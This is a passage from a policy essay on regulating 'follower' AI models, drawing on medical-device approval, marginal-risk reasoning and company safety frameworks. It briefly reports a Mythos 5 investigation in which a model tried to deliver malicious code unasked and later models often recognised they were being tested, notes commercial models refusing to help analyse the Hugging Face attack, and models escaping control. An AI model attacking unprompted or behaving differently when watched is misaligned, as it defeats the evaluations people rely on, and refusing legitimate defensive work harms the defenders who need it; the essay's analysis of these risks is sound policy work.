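Hip implants with a metal ball and a metal socket were among the high-risk devices that could still take this route. In 2005 the FDA cleared one of them, the ASR XL, without a clinical trial. The metal surfaces rubbed together and shed particles, which damaged the surrounding tissue in some patients. DePuy, the maker, recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. Records from England and Wales showed that about one patient in eight had needed the implant replaced within five years. In 2016 the FDA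 required premarket approval for metal-on-metal hips. Registries detected the problem by following patients for years, which a comparison before sale could not do.

The FDA had meanwhile asked the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, to review the 510(k) route. In 2011 the institute's committee concluded that the route generally does not assess whether a device is safe and effective, because it compares new devices with earlier ones that mostly never had that assessment. The committee recommended replacing the route, but the FDA kept it. The committee did not conclude that the devices already on sale were generally unsafe.

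The law even lets makers use a predicate that has turned out to be dangerous. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), a study in the medical journal JAMA, looked at 156 cases between 2017 and 2021 in which a device cleared under section 510(k) had a Class I recall, the FDA's most serious kind, for faults that are likely to injure or kill. Of these devices, 44.1% had predicates with Class I recalls, and 48.1% later served as predicates for other devices. The study also found that devices descended from recalled products were more than six times as likely to have a Class I recall as devices whose relatives had no recalls, according to ScienceBlog's *Loophole enables FDA approval of unsafe medical devices*. The researchers blamed the law, not the FDA.

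The study is good evidence that dangerous devices tend to have dangerous predicates, but weaker evidence that approval by comparison makes them dangerous. A ventilator can fail in more lethal ways than a bandage, so recalls will be common among both a ventilator's predicates and the later devices approved by comparison with it, whatever the law requires. This may account for part of the sixfold difference. A recall may also follow from a manufacturing fault unrelated to the predicate's design.

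In *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices*, Dubin, Simon and colleagues (2021) reviewed 28,556 devices and found that those with full premarket approval had 2.7 times the hazard of recall (the rate of recalls over time) of those cleared through the shorter 510(k) route, and 7.3 times the hazard of a high-risk recall. This is probably because the full route handles the most dangerous products, such as implants that keep the heart beating. Devices cleared through 510(k) accounted for 97% of the recalled devices, but they also made up the great majority of devices. For ordinary devices, the shorter route seems to work tolerably well. Among the 3,194 plastic surgery devices that Dhawan and colleagues examined, 6.2% had a recall and only 0.3% had a Class I recall.

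AI developers today are in much the same position as device makers were in 1976. Capable models are already on sale, and if the law let followers use any of them as a reference, it would treat them as safe without anyone having checked. The device record suggests that this could be acceptable for models that can do little harm, but it is much harder to justify for a model that can break into computer networks or help with a biological weapon.

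### How small differences add up

Approval by comparison can also let small changes add up when each new product can become the reference for the next. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes how a series of clearances, each allowing a slight change in materials, power source or use, can produce a device very different from the original. The study links this predicate creep to the failures of metal-on-metal hips and surgical meshes.

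The same thing could happen with followers. Suppose that a reference model gives harmful answers to 5% of dangerous requests, and that the law lets each follower be up to two percentage points worse than the model it is compared with. If every follower uses the whole allowance, the rates are:

| Model | Compared with the previous model | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 5% | 5% |
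| First follower | 7% | 7% |
| Second follower | 9% | 7% |
| Third follower | 11% | 7% |
| Fourth follower | 13% | 7% |
| Fifth follower | 15% | 7% |

If the reference model's rate of harmful answers is h and the equivalence margin is m, the last of n followers in a chain can reach a rate of h + nm. All five followers in the example pass their own test, yet the last gives three times as many harmful answers as the original. If a new follower appeared every four months, the rate would triple in 20 months.

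The result is worse if the margin is proportional. Moving from 5% to 7% is a 40% increase, and five successive 40% increases bring the rate from 5% to about 27%.

These are the worst cases. Some developers will do better than their reference model, and a careful one could bring the rate back down. But a developer that wants to save money on safeguards has a strong incentive to use the margin, and it may also be allowed to choose the weakest model on the market as its reference.

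Creep can also leave new risks out of the comparison. One follower might match a chatbot's refusals and gain approval. The next might match that follower's refusals but also be able to run programs and work unattended for hours. For a model like that, refusing dangerous requests is only part of being safe. The Mythos 5 case shows this, because nobody had asked that model to attack anyone.

The simplest solution is to compare every follower with the same fixed reference model. The rate then cannot exceed h + m, which is 7% in the example. Makers of generic drugs usually do this, comparing their products with the original drug rather than with another company's copy.

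A fixed reference costs more than it may seem to:

- Somebody has to keep the old model running, with its safeguards, for as long as followers need it. Its developer may prefer to retire it, and gains nothing by helping competitors.
- Old test results lose their value as the questions leak into training data. The tester has to write new questions and put both models through them.
- The reference model becomes a poor guide as abilities grow. A harmful answer from a model that can barely write an attack is less serious than one from a model that can carry out the whole attack, so an equal rate of harmful answers no longer means equal risk.
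- The standard stays where it was even if later developers find much better safeguards.

The regulator could deal with the last two problems by replacing the reference model from time to time. But each new reference would need a full safety showing, because the creep would begin again if the regulator judged it safe only by its resemblance to the old one.

An overall limit would be another way to stop the creep. If the law also barred any model that gave harmful answers to more than 8% of dangerous requests, the first follower in the table would pass and the second, at 9%, would fail. This would require little extra testing, because the tester already measures the rate. But someone has to decide that 8% is acceptable and 9% is not, which makes the limit an absolute standard.

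### Whether developers could make a full showing

The main objection to an absolute standard is that nobody yet knows how to show that a model meets one. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which wants approval before sale, concedes that risk modelling for these models is "poor or non-existent". *Certified Safe* treats demonstrating safety as perhaps the most troubling obstacle to its own scheme. The regulator would have to list every condition for safe release, and the developer would need a reliable experiment for each. Carpenter and Ezell, in their work on whether drug regulation suits AI, also raise the difficulty of listing the conditions.

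In the Mythos 5 investigation, Anthropic's later models did far better than Mythos 5 in the 100 scenarios, and Claude Opus 5.5 never tried to deliver malicious code. But the later models also suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't tell whether the newer models are safer or just better at recognising a test. If AISI's specialists can't settle that with access to the models' full reasoning, a developer would struggle to prove to a regulator that its model is safe.

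People who favour comparison think a relative test is the best available. If the test exaggerates or understates danger equally for both models, the error mostly cancels out when the two are compared.

The error may not be equal for both models, though. A follower that recognises tests more often than its reference model could look safer while being more dangerous. Comparing Mythos 5 with Opus 5.5 may involve this error. The weakness of current tests is therefore a problem for both positions, but a greater one for a full showing, where the result has to be interpreted without a comparison.

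A full showing is also less demanding than the objection implies. Even the FDA approves drugs that it knows will harm some patients. An AI regulator could similarly begin with a short list of dangers that researchers can already test for, such as help with cyberattacks, and set a limit for each. Passing would show that the model meets those limits, but would not rule out other dangers. This is much less than proof of safety, but more than a developer shows by matching a model that nobody has assessed.

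Cost is a separate difficulty. The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that expensive approval could reduce the number of developers and help the largest companies, and it suggests lighter requirements for smaller firms with fewer users. Lighter requirements might work for a company that runs its model as a service, because the number of users limits how far harm can spread. They are a poor fit for open-weight followers, because anyone in the world can run a model once a small firm publishes it.

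A relative test is most useful when the difference between two models is too large for these uncertainties to matter, as it was between GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 in SaferAI's tests. A regulator could reject the claim that the two models' refusals were equivalent without a theory of absolute risk, but would need one to decide whether a follower that did match Opus 4.7 was safe enough to release.

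## The case that a follower adds little risk

The third position is that a follower's release usually doesn't make the public less safe, because the harm is already possible. Requiring equivalence and requiring a full safety showing are both based on the assumption that it does. Suppose anyone can download a model that writes working cyberattacks and refuses nothing. A second model with the same ability gives attackers little they didn't already have. Blocking the second model, or putting its developer through months of tests, would prevent few attacks.

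On this view, a regulator should look at marginal risk. Let R(S) be the chance of a catastrophe over the next year when people can use the set of models S. The marginal risk of a follower f is then

R(S + f) − R(S)

If S already contains an unguarded model that can do everything f can do, the two terms should be almost equal, even if R(S) is very high. Even expensive safeguards on f would hardly reduce the total risk, because attackers would use the other model.

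This argument works only if people can misuse the existing model. A closed leader therefore belongs in S with its filters on. If those filters stop most attackers, the first follower to offer the same ability without them adds a great deal of risk. To defend releasing GLM-5.3, for example, Z.ai would have to point to an earlier unguarded model that could build complete attacks on its own, rather than to Claude.

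A developer might also argue that someone else will soon release a comparable model anyway. Even so, releasing its own model first adds risk during the months in between, which defenders could have spent repairing their software.

### How the baseline changes the answer

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. Suppose a small team trying to make a biological weapon has a 1% chance of success without AI, 2% with the best models of 2023, and 10% with the riskiest model available today. If a new follower would raise the chance to 11%, it adds 1 percentage point over today's riskiest model, 9 over the best models of 2023, and 10 over no AI.

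| Baseline | Chance at the baseline | Chance with the follower | Risk the follower adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1% | 11% | 10 points |
| Best models of 2023 | 2% | 11% | 9 points |
| Riskiest model available now | 10% | 11% | 1 point |

Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, call the last of these a "post-AI" baseline. Their "pre-AI" baseline is a world without modern AI, such as one with only the technology of 2023. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies used baselines inconsistently. They warn that under a post-AI baseline, each model can look safe while the combined risk becomes unacceptable.

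A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum points out that such a baseline could handicap a developer whose rivals keep weaker safeguards. Threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. If laboratory equipment became much cheaper, evaluators using a 2023 baseline could mistake danger from the equipment for danger from a new model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both use fixed baselines for at least some of their danger thresholds. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet Californian and European law, measures how much a model helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools of 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for models that could replace the rare specialists a team would need to design a new weapon, and it compares them with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. Under either test,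 a developer couldn't argue that a follower is below the threshold because it only matches an existing model. Both companies consider competitors mainly at a later stage, when deciding how much protection a dangerous model needs.

### What company policies allow

By October 2025, thirteen organisations had published frameworks for managing severe risks from their models. Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the organisations (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors' models.

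OpenAI has the most explicit clause. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company may lower its safeguards for a dangerous capability if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with that capability and without comparable safeguards. It must meet three conditions:

- It judges that the change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
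- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

Under a separate passage, OpenAI's safety advisers are supposed to consider the risk from other developers' models whenever they decide whether safeguards are sufficient. That passage doesn't repeat the three conditions, so competitors' models could influence an ordinary release decision without any public announcement. Critics singled out the competitor clause when OpenAI published the framework, according to Fortune (2025).

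OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thought most of it, dating from 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still used the framework to classify Astra, the first model the company had placed at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity.

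Anthropic has changed its approach more. Under its 2023 policy, it could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being on track to cause an imminent global catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act.

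In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. The old version set demanding safeguards and allowed exceptions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, explains that the new version starts from a lower level of future safeguards and adds stronger ones only if other companies do the same or Anthropic has a clear lead. Anthropic kept its existing protections but dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. In April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always warned in earlier versions that it might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepts that the company let people think it was more firmly bound.

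The version that took effect in July 2026 sets conditions on the marginal argument. If Anthropic finds that the industry is imposing high risk, and goes ahead partly because its own share is small, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and how much the comparison influenced its decision. If that reasoning plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the decision.

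The same policy also includes a voluntary promise of equivalent safety. If all competitors with extremely capable models can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, Anthropic promises to match or exceed their safety, and to delay its own models until it can. But the promise doesn't apply if even one of those competitors can't make that case, and that competitor could well be a follower.

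In February 2025, Google DeepMind said its adoption of the framework might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar measures. It removed that line in September 2025, but kept a provision for adjusting its security levels when a model is no more capable than publicly available models with weaker security.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon make the comparison earlier, when they decide whether a model is dangerous. Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reaches the "critical" level only if a particular disaster couldn't happen without it. A follower could rarely reach that level, because another model reached the same capabilities first. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon considers whether a model gives help beyond what public research and existing tools provide. Under rules like these, a follower might need no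 special safeguards.

### When the risk of misuse stays level

A developer that says its follower model won't increase misuse is assuming that attackers know of the riskier model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both. A leader that wants to relax its filters relies on the same three conditions. Williams and colleagues rate even the first two as questionable.

If a well-known company released a follower model without safeguards, it would make the dangerous ability available to people who had never heard of an equally dangerous model from a small company.

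The condition about switching is especially doubtful for followers, because they are often cheaper and easier to use than the models they match. Suppose 100 people want to carry out a certain attack, and an existing unguarded model could help them but needs expensive hardware, so only 50 of them can run it. If a follower is no more capable but runs on an ordinary computer, 80 of them might be able to use it, which would add 30 potential attackers.

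An attacker could also use one model to find flaws in software and another to carry out a long intrusion. Two models with the same score on a broad index could differ in how well they do each of these tasks.

The argument is strongest when the existing model is famous, free and easy to run. It is also strong for the risk of theft, because a thief has little reason to steal a model weaker than one anyone can download. The European Union's code of practice relaxes some of its security requirements on that basis.

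Even where the conditions hold, the developer has to show that they do. It needs to know what the other model can do, how well that model's safeguards work and how much extra risk its own release would add. Companies find it hard to establish what even their own models can do. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections before it had settled whether the model needed them. Judging a competitor's closed model is harder, since the competitor's public statements may leave things out or exaggerate the model's abilities. If a company overestimates a competitor's capability, or underestimates its safeguards, the company will relax its own safeguards too soon. A company under commercial pressure has a motive to make both mistakes. Comparison with an open-weight model is more reliable, because anyone can test the model directly.

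### Accidents and loss of control

The counterfactual argument is much weaker for accidents, because they increase with the number of users. Williams and colleagues count harm to users' mental health as a type of accident.

Suppose a leader's model seriously harms one user in 100,000 each year, while a follower harms three. The follower attracts 10 million users, of whom 6 million switch from the leader and 4 million are new to AI. The extra harm is:

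- 6 million × 2/100,000 = 120 people among those who switched
- 4 million × 3/100,000 = 120 people among the new users

That makes 240 more people harmed each year. If the follower were as safe as the leader, the figure would be 40, all of them new users. Better safeguards on the follower would prevent the other 200 injuries, regardless of how many other models were on the market. A full comparison would also count the people who benefited from good advice, but counting them wouldn't reduce the value of the safeguards.

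Loss-of-control risks add up in a similar way. If each of two models has a 1% chance of escaping human control and causing a disaster, and the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99² = 1.99%

or about 2%. With ten such models it is 9.6%. The tenth adds nearly as much as the first, so the existence of the other nine is no excuse for it.

Independence is a strong assumption. A follower that copied its reference model's methods might share the same flaw and fail in the same circumstances, so the total for two models would be between 1% and 2%. Williams and colleagues worry more about interaction. Escaped models could amplify each other's harmful behaviour or exchange code and strategies, which could raise the total above 2%.

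The calculation also changes when each model is very dangerous. If every model had a 50% chance of causing the disaster, the first would add 50 percentage points of risk, the second 25 and the third 12.5. The third developer could correctly say that it added much less risk than the first, but this would be true only because the first two models had already made the disaster likely.

### How standards can erode

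Marginal reasoning can also weaken safeguards across the industry. Williams and colleagues describe how this can happen suddenly, when one careless developer lowers the baseline for everyone. Suppose a leader blocks 95% of dangerous requests and an equally capable follower blocks 40%. The leader's managers then have a commercial reason to block less and a policy that may allow it. If the leader were OpenAI, blocking 41% would satisfy its promise to stay more protective than the other developer. The main protection against this is OpenAI's condition that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, but OpenAI gives no figure for that.

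Erosion can also be gradual. If five companies each make a change every three months that adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe, the total rises by four points in a year. Every change looks small to the company that makes it. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It resembles predicate creep in medical devices, except that several companies can raise the risk at the same time. Limiting how much risk each release may add won't prevent it, because a company can split a large increase into several small ones. A regulator would also have to limit how fast the total may rise.

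There is little evidence that this is already happening. In its July 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, in which one company pauses for safety while others move ahead without strong protection, had "not yet arisen". It is clearer that policies have weakened than that safeguards have. Williams and Freund broadly accept Anthropic's reasons for rewriting its policy but worry that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

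### Whether others' recklessness is an excuse

Many people would reject the marginal argument on moral grounds. If a laboratory handled dangerous viruses so carelessly that it had a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, its conduct wouldn't become acceptable because another laboratory was equally careless. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

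On the other side, they note that when several laboratories already work with a virus, people sometimes accept that one more adds relatively little risk. But those laboratories work under strict supervision that AI developers mostly don't have.

Courts may not accept the excuse either. Williams and colleagues imagine a worker who breathes in asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each company could say that the worker would have fallen ill even without exposure at its mine. In some jurisdictions, courts would still hold all five liable.

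Another objection is that there are too few leading developers for any one developer's share of the risk to be negligible. If ten equally dangerous developers together create a 10% chance of catastrophe, each is responsible for about one percentage point. Few people would let a company run a 1% risk of catastrophe if it were the only one doing so.

The best defence of the marginal view is that a company can control only its own conduct. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer could no longer do safety research. Keeping a promise to pause could then make the world less safe. Williams and Freund add that it is better for a company to be honest about such limits than to make commitments it won't keep. Anthropic's old policy would have given it an incentive to claim that its marginal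 risk was small even when it wasn't.

This is a serious defence of a leader that might otherwise fall behind, but it depends on the careful company doing some good by staying competitive. A follower with no safeguards and no safety research can't claim to do that good. The defence also treats other developers' behaviour as fixed, which is reasonable for a company acting alone, but a regulator that can set rules for all of them doesn't have to accept it.

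### How the argument excuses both developers

Suppose attackers can switch freely between two equally capable models. Removing the safeguards from either one then does as much damage as removing them from both, so the same reasoning can be used to excuse the follower and then the leader.

| Leader | Follower | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Guarded | Guarded | 1% |
| Guarded | Unguarded | 5% |
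| Unguarded | Guarded | 5% |
| Unguarded | Unguarded | 5% |

The follower's developer says that the leader already has the capability, and releases its model without safeguards. The leader then removes its own safeguards, saying that an equally capable model without them is on the market.

The follower's excuse that its model adds no risk was false at first, because releasing the model raised the risk of catastrophe from 1% to 5%. The follower had treated a guarded capability as if anyone could misuse it. When the leader makes the same excuse, it is true, because the leader's change adds no risk. But once the leader has acted, the follower's excuse becomes true as well, because restoring its safeguards would leave the risk at 5%. Each developer can then correctly deny that its own model adds risk, although together they have made catastrophe five times as likely.

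A regulator could prevent the first step by requiring the follower to include the leader's safeguards in the baseline. Once both developers have removed their safeguards, only a rule that binds both can bring the risk back to 1%. Even that rule may fail if the follower's weights are already public, because people will keep their copies.

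## The case against a release condition for followers

Someone can accept that a follower adds risk and still oppose any condition on its release, because the condition might do more harm than good or might not work. American critics made many of the arguments for this view in May 2026, after Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the government might allow advanced models onto the market only once they were "proven safe", like an FDA drug. The White House soon softened his remark. The critics mainly objected to requiring full proof of safety from leading models, and some of their arguments are weaker against a rule that only requires a follower to be as safe as a model already on sale.

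### The cost of delay

*An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe*, an essay in the newsletter Out of Control, starts with the FDA's delays in approving beta blockers, which treat high blood pressure and heart disease. The FDA first approved one of them, propranolol, in 1968, three years after it became available in Europe, and did not approve it for high blood pressure and angina until 1978. The essay cites estimates that these and related delays caused thousands of deaths a year. It argues that FDA officials are too cautious because they are blamed when a drug harms someone but not when patients die waiting. It also contrasts the 10 to 15 years a typical drug takes to get from discovery to registration with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. Castro (2026), in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, draws a similar contrast with aircraft,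 whose safety reviews take five to nine years.

A follower's review would probably be much shorter. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, expects the simplest audits to take a few weeks to a few months. The voluntary American review gives the government up to 30 days with a model before its planned release, and Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order* notes that an earlier version allowed 90. But Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, points out that the executive order sets no deadlines for the government to respond, which makes a release hard to plan.

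Even a short delay matters in this market. A three-month delay is 20–30% of the life of a model that lasts 10 to 15 months, and it would double the lag of a follower that was three months behind.

The beta blocker comparison suits leading models better than followers, though. Patients who needed propranolol in 1967 could not get the same benefit from a drug already on sale. People waiting for a follower can usually buy the reference model, so a delay mainly means they pay more, as patients do when a generic arrives late. A delay does more harm to people who can't afford the reference model or who need a model they can run on their own machines.

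### Protection for the leader

Established companies can afford an approval process much more easily than startups can. Lyons (2026), in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for a licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons doesn't doubt Altman's sincerity but quotes the economist Harold Demsetz, who said that utilities had often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition".

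An equivalence rule would also be risky because the leader's product would set the standard. A leader could add an expensive safeguard that did little good, and its rivals might have to match it. Letting followers reach the same level of safety by other means would reduce this problem, but the leader would still control access to the reference model. Even the voluntary American review may have favoured large companies. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the big companies had read the unpublished rules, while the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

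*Frontier AI Auditing* gives loose estimates of what audits would cost:

| Type of audit | Length | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Limited, relying heavily on what the company reports | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 |
| Moderate, relying mainly on direct evidence | Several months | $1 million or more |
| High or very high assurance | Continuous | Several million dollars a year |

A $1 million audit would equal 0.1% of a developer's $1 billion annual budget, but 18% of DeepSeek's published, and disputed, training cost of $5.6 million.

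The public also loses if such costs keep cheap competitors out. Drug prices generally fall when a generic arrives, and fall further as more makers compete. According to MIT Sloan, Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue found that open AI models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at release and cost 87% less to run. They estimated that customers could save about $25 billion a year by switching to open models wherever it made sense.

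That estimate is not the cost of a release condition, because it covers all open models, and customers could keep using the older ones while a new one was under review. Part of the saving is a transfer from the leading companies to their customers. Much of the switching to open models may also have happened already. The study found that open models handled about 20% of the text that passed through OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models. Tunguz's *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* gives a later figure of 69.1%.

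Still, the delay could easily cost more than the audit. Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year on a closed model and could do the same work with a new follower for 87% less. A three-month wait costs that customer $217,500 in lost savings. Five such customers would together lose more than a $1 million audit costs. A regulator that wants to protect cheap competition should therefore care more about setting a firm deadline than about the audit fee.

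### Cheaper than a full showing, dearer than nothing

Supporters of abbreviated approval can reply that it makes entry cheaper, as it did for generic drugs. Whether they are right depends on what the law would otherwise require. Suppose a full showing costs a follower's developer $1 million and a comparison with the reference model costs $450,000:

| Without the comparison, the law requires | Cost without it | Cost with it | Effect on the follower |
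|---|---|---|---|
| A full showing | $1,000,000 | $450,000 | Saves $550,000 |
| Nothing | $0 | $450,000 | Adds $450,000 |

The comparison might cost more than this, since the tester has to examine two models. Whatever the exact figures, the critics are right that an equivalence rule raises the cost of entry in a country where review is voluntary.

The United States may no longer be such a country. *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026), a July article for the libertarian Cato Institute, reports that when Anthropic widened access to its Fable and Mythos models, the government used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using them, even those living in the United States. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply that it shut the models down, and Fable stayed unavailable for weeks. Londoño calls the voluntary review "a licensing system in disguise". *The Many Open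 Questions* (Conner, 2026) also describes it as de facto licensing, and notes that as of October the government still had not published the framework or made clear which models it covered.

Londoño expects any approval agency to favour established companies, punish its political enemies and create legal uncertainty. But he thinks the informal American system may be worse than an "FDA for AI", because a formal agency would have to give technical reasons and allow appeals. He wants Congress to pass a law that applies only to significant risks. These are objections to broad or arbitrary approval, and they are compatible with a narrow test that has published standards. If followers come under informal pressure to submit to review, such a test might burden them less than the present system does.

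### No single use to approve

The FDA approves a drug for a stated use, so it can weigh the benefits and harms for the patients who would take it. A general-purpose model has no stated use, and its skill at finding software flaws can help a company repair its network or help a criminal attack one.

Lyons adds that a drug has a fixed chemistry and measurable, if complex, risks, whereas a language model can respond to a nearly infinite range of requests. Developers with full access to their own models still can't eliminate hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact. Lyons doubts that a government could do better and warns that certifying a model as "safe" would give the public false confidence.

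These are strong objections to any certificate of general safety, including a certificate that a follower is "as safe as" its reference model. They are much weaker against a test for specific dangers. A regulator can measure how much two models help someone attack a computer network without listing everything else that people might do with them. The certificate would then have to name the dangers tested, so that people don't assume it covers others, such as bad medical advice.

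Castro compares AI models with speech and publishing, which American law generally punishes after the fact instead of licensing beforehand. Out of Control also suggests that drug-style approval would probably be unconstitutional. The analogy is stronger for a model that writes essays than for one that breaks into networks on its own, but a law covering both would probably face a court challenge.

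### What open weights offer

In July 2026 Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter urging policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". The signatories argue that open weights let a university or small business build on an advanced model without training one, keep control of its own data and avoid dependence on a single supplier. Outside researchers can also examine the model and find its weaknesses. Microsoft counted more than 270 signatory organisations by August 3, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). In December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked American lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight models, according to Dille's *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*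 (2026).

Commercial interests explain some of this support. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run. Anthropic, which had not signed by late July, sells access to closed models. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) makes this point but also reports that Google and OpenAI signed, even though most of their models are closed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objects that developers cannot revoke or update weights once they are public. The signatories accept that the risks are "real and distinct" and that modified copies are hard to trace. They argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. Hugging Face had this problem when it was attacked and commercial models refused to analyse the attack.

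A release condition could also slow down independent research. Helen Toner, quoted by Encode, said that many of the most worrying risks come from how developers use models internally, and that barriers to release would make outside experts wait longer for access. Her point applies most directly to leading models, but outside experts can usually study a closed reference model only through its interface, so an open-weight follower may be their first chance to examine the inner workings of a model that capable.

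The effect of a release condition on these benefits depends on the test. If testers compared an altered open-weight follower with a closed model that had its safeguards in place, the condition would be close to a ban, and the public would lose almost all the benefits. A brief review for a few severe dangers would mostly just delay the benefits. The letter itself describes rigorous evaluation favourably and does not reject every test. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* goes further by including a test in its plan to increase open releases. American laboratories would get an exemption from competition law so that they could cooperate on security. In return, they would regularly publish the weights of capable models that had passed independent risk evaluations.

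### Rules for the whole developer

People who reject a release condition usually propose an alternative. One way to compare these alternatives is to apply each to a hypothetical developer that spends $50 million a year and publishes the weights of a model that can carry out complete cyberattacks and refuses no requests.

In a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating each large developer as a whole. Their sample law would cover anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development of broadly capable AI. The duties could range from regular disclosures to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear power plants. A regulator wouldn't have to decide when an updated model counts as new, and could also address dangers that no model test would reveal, such as a developer's failure to protect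 an important algorithm from theft.

Ball and Ramakrishnan contrast AI regulation with drug regulation. Drug development changes little from year to year, and a pill rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does after it leaves the factory. An AI service can become more dangerous overnight, much as a bank's products can when the bank is badly run. This is a good reason to supervise companies that run closed models, but a weaker one for open-weight models, because developers have little influence over them after release.

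These rules would not cover the $50 million developer. Amazon almost certainly spends enough to be covered, so the rules would apply to its follower, Ergo, but not to an equally capable model from a small laboratory. This gap in coverage may widen. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) predicts diminishing returns from extra computing, which would let developers with little money come close to the leaders. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that dangerous abilities may spread to models well behind the leaders, and say they have no very good answer to this.

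Lawmakers could lower the spending threshold, but that would burden many harmless startups. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests instead defining the most advanced developers as companies that, in the past year, produced a system no more than three months behind the best at the time. By Raschka's measure, Kimi K3.1 Pro was close enough to the leaders when its weights came out that Moonshot would qualify however little it spent. On Epoch AI's cybersecurity scores, GLM-5.3 was too far behind to qualify its developer.

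Dangerous capabilities could trigger the release condition instead. Ball and Ramakrishnan object that nobody knows in advance which properties will prove dangerous or how to measure them, and that developers would have a reason not to look for them. The first objection is weaker for followers, because testers have already learned from the reference model what to look for. The second still applies, so someone other than the developer would have to run the tests.

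### Liability and rules on use

Lyons would rely on lawsuits and on companies' concern for their reputations. Courts would learn from actual injuries which design choices cause harm, and industry standards would follow. As an example of self-policing, Lyons cites Anthropic, which in April 2026 withheld its Mythos model from the public and gave selected companies access to strengthen their defences. This gave defenders time but did not bind other companies, and Z.ai released the unguarded GLM-5.3 only months later.

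Liability also has little effect on a developer that can't pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose the $50 million developer has assets of $50 million and its model has a 1% chance of enabling an attack that costs $5 billion. The expected harm is $50 million. But the developer can lose no more than its assets, so its expected loss is at most 1% of $50 million, or $500,000. It would save money by not spending $2 million on safeguards, even if they halved the expected harm. A victim would also have to show that the attacker used this model, persuade a court to hold the developer liable for a stranger's crime, and collect the money, perhaps from abroad. Compulsory insurance could help developers pay, but somebody would have to check for it before release.

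Rules on use regulate what people do with a model. They could require a bank to test a cheap follower before using it to judge loan applications, which would help with accidents and unfair decisions. They would do little to stop criminals, who are already breaking the law. They can also be more burdensome than rules on developers. Ball and Ramakrishnan think a 2025 Texas bill might have required a company to write an impact assessment just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the ad.

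Voluntary agreements have a similar gap. In October, Londoño (2026, *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*) welcomed a set of commitments by the White House and some leading AI companies as "in many ways a positive step". Those commitments don't bind a follower's developer that hasn't signed them.

### Stronger defences

Castro argues that advanced AI has made it easier to exploit computer systems that were already insecure, and that governments should focus on fixing those systems. Castro also wants more money for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that tests advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour huge investment in protecting critical infrastructure if dangerous abilities spread widely.

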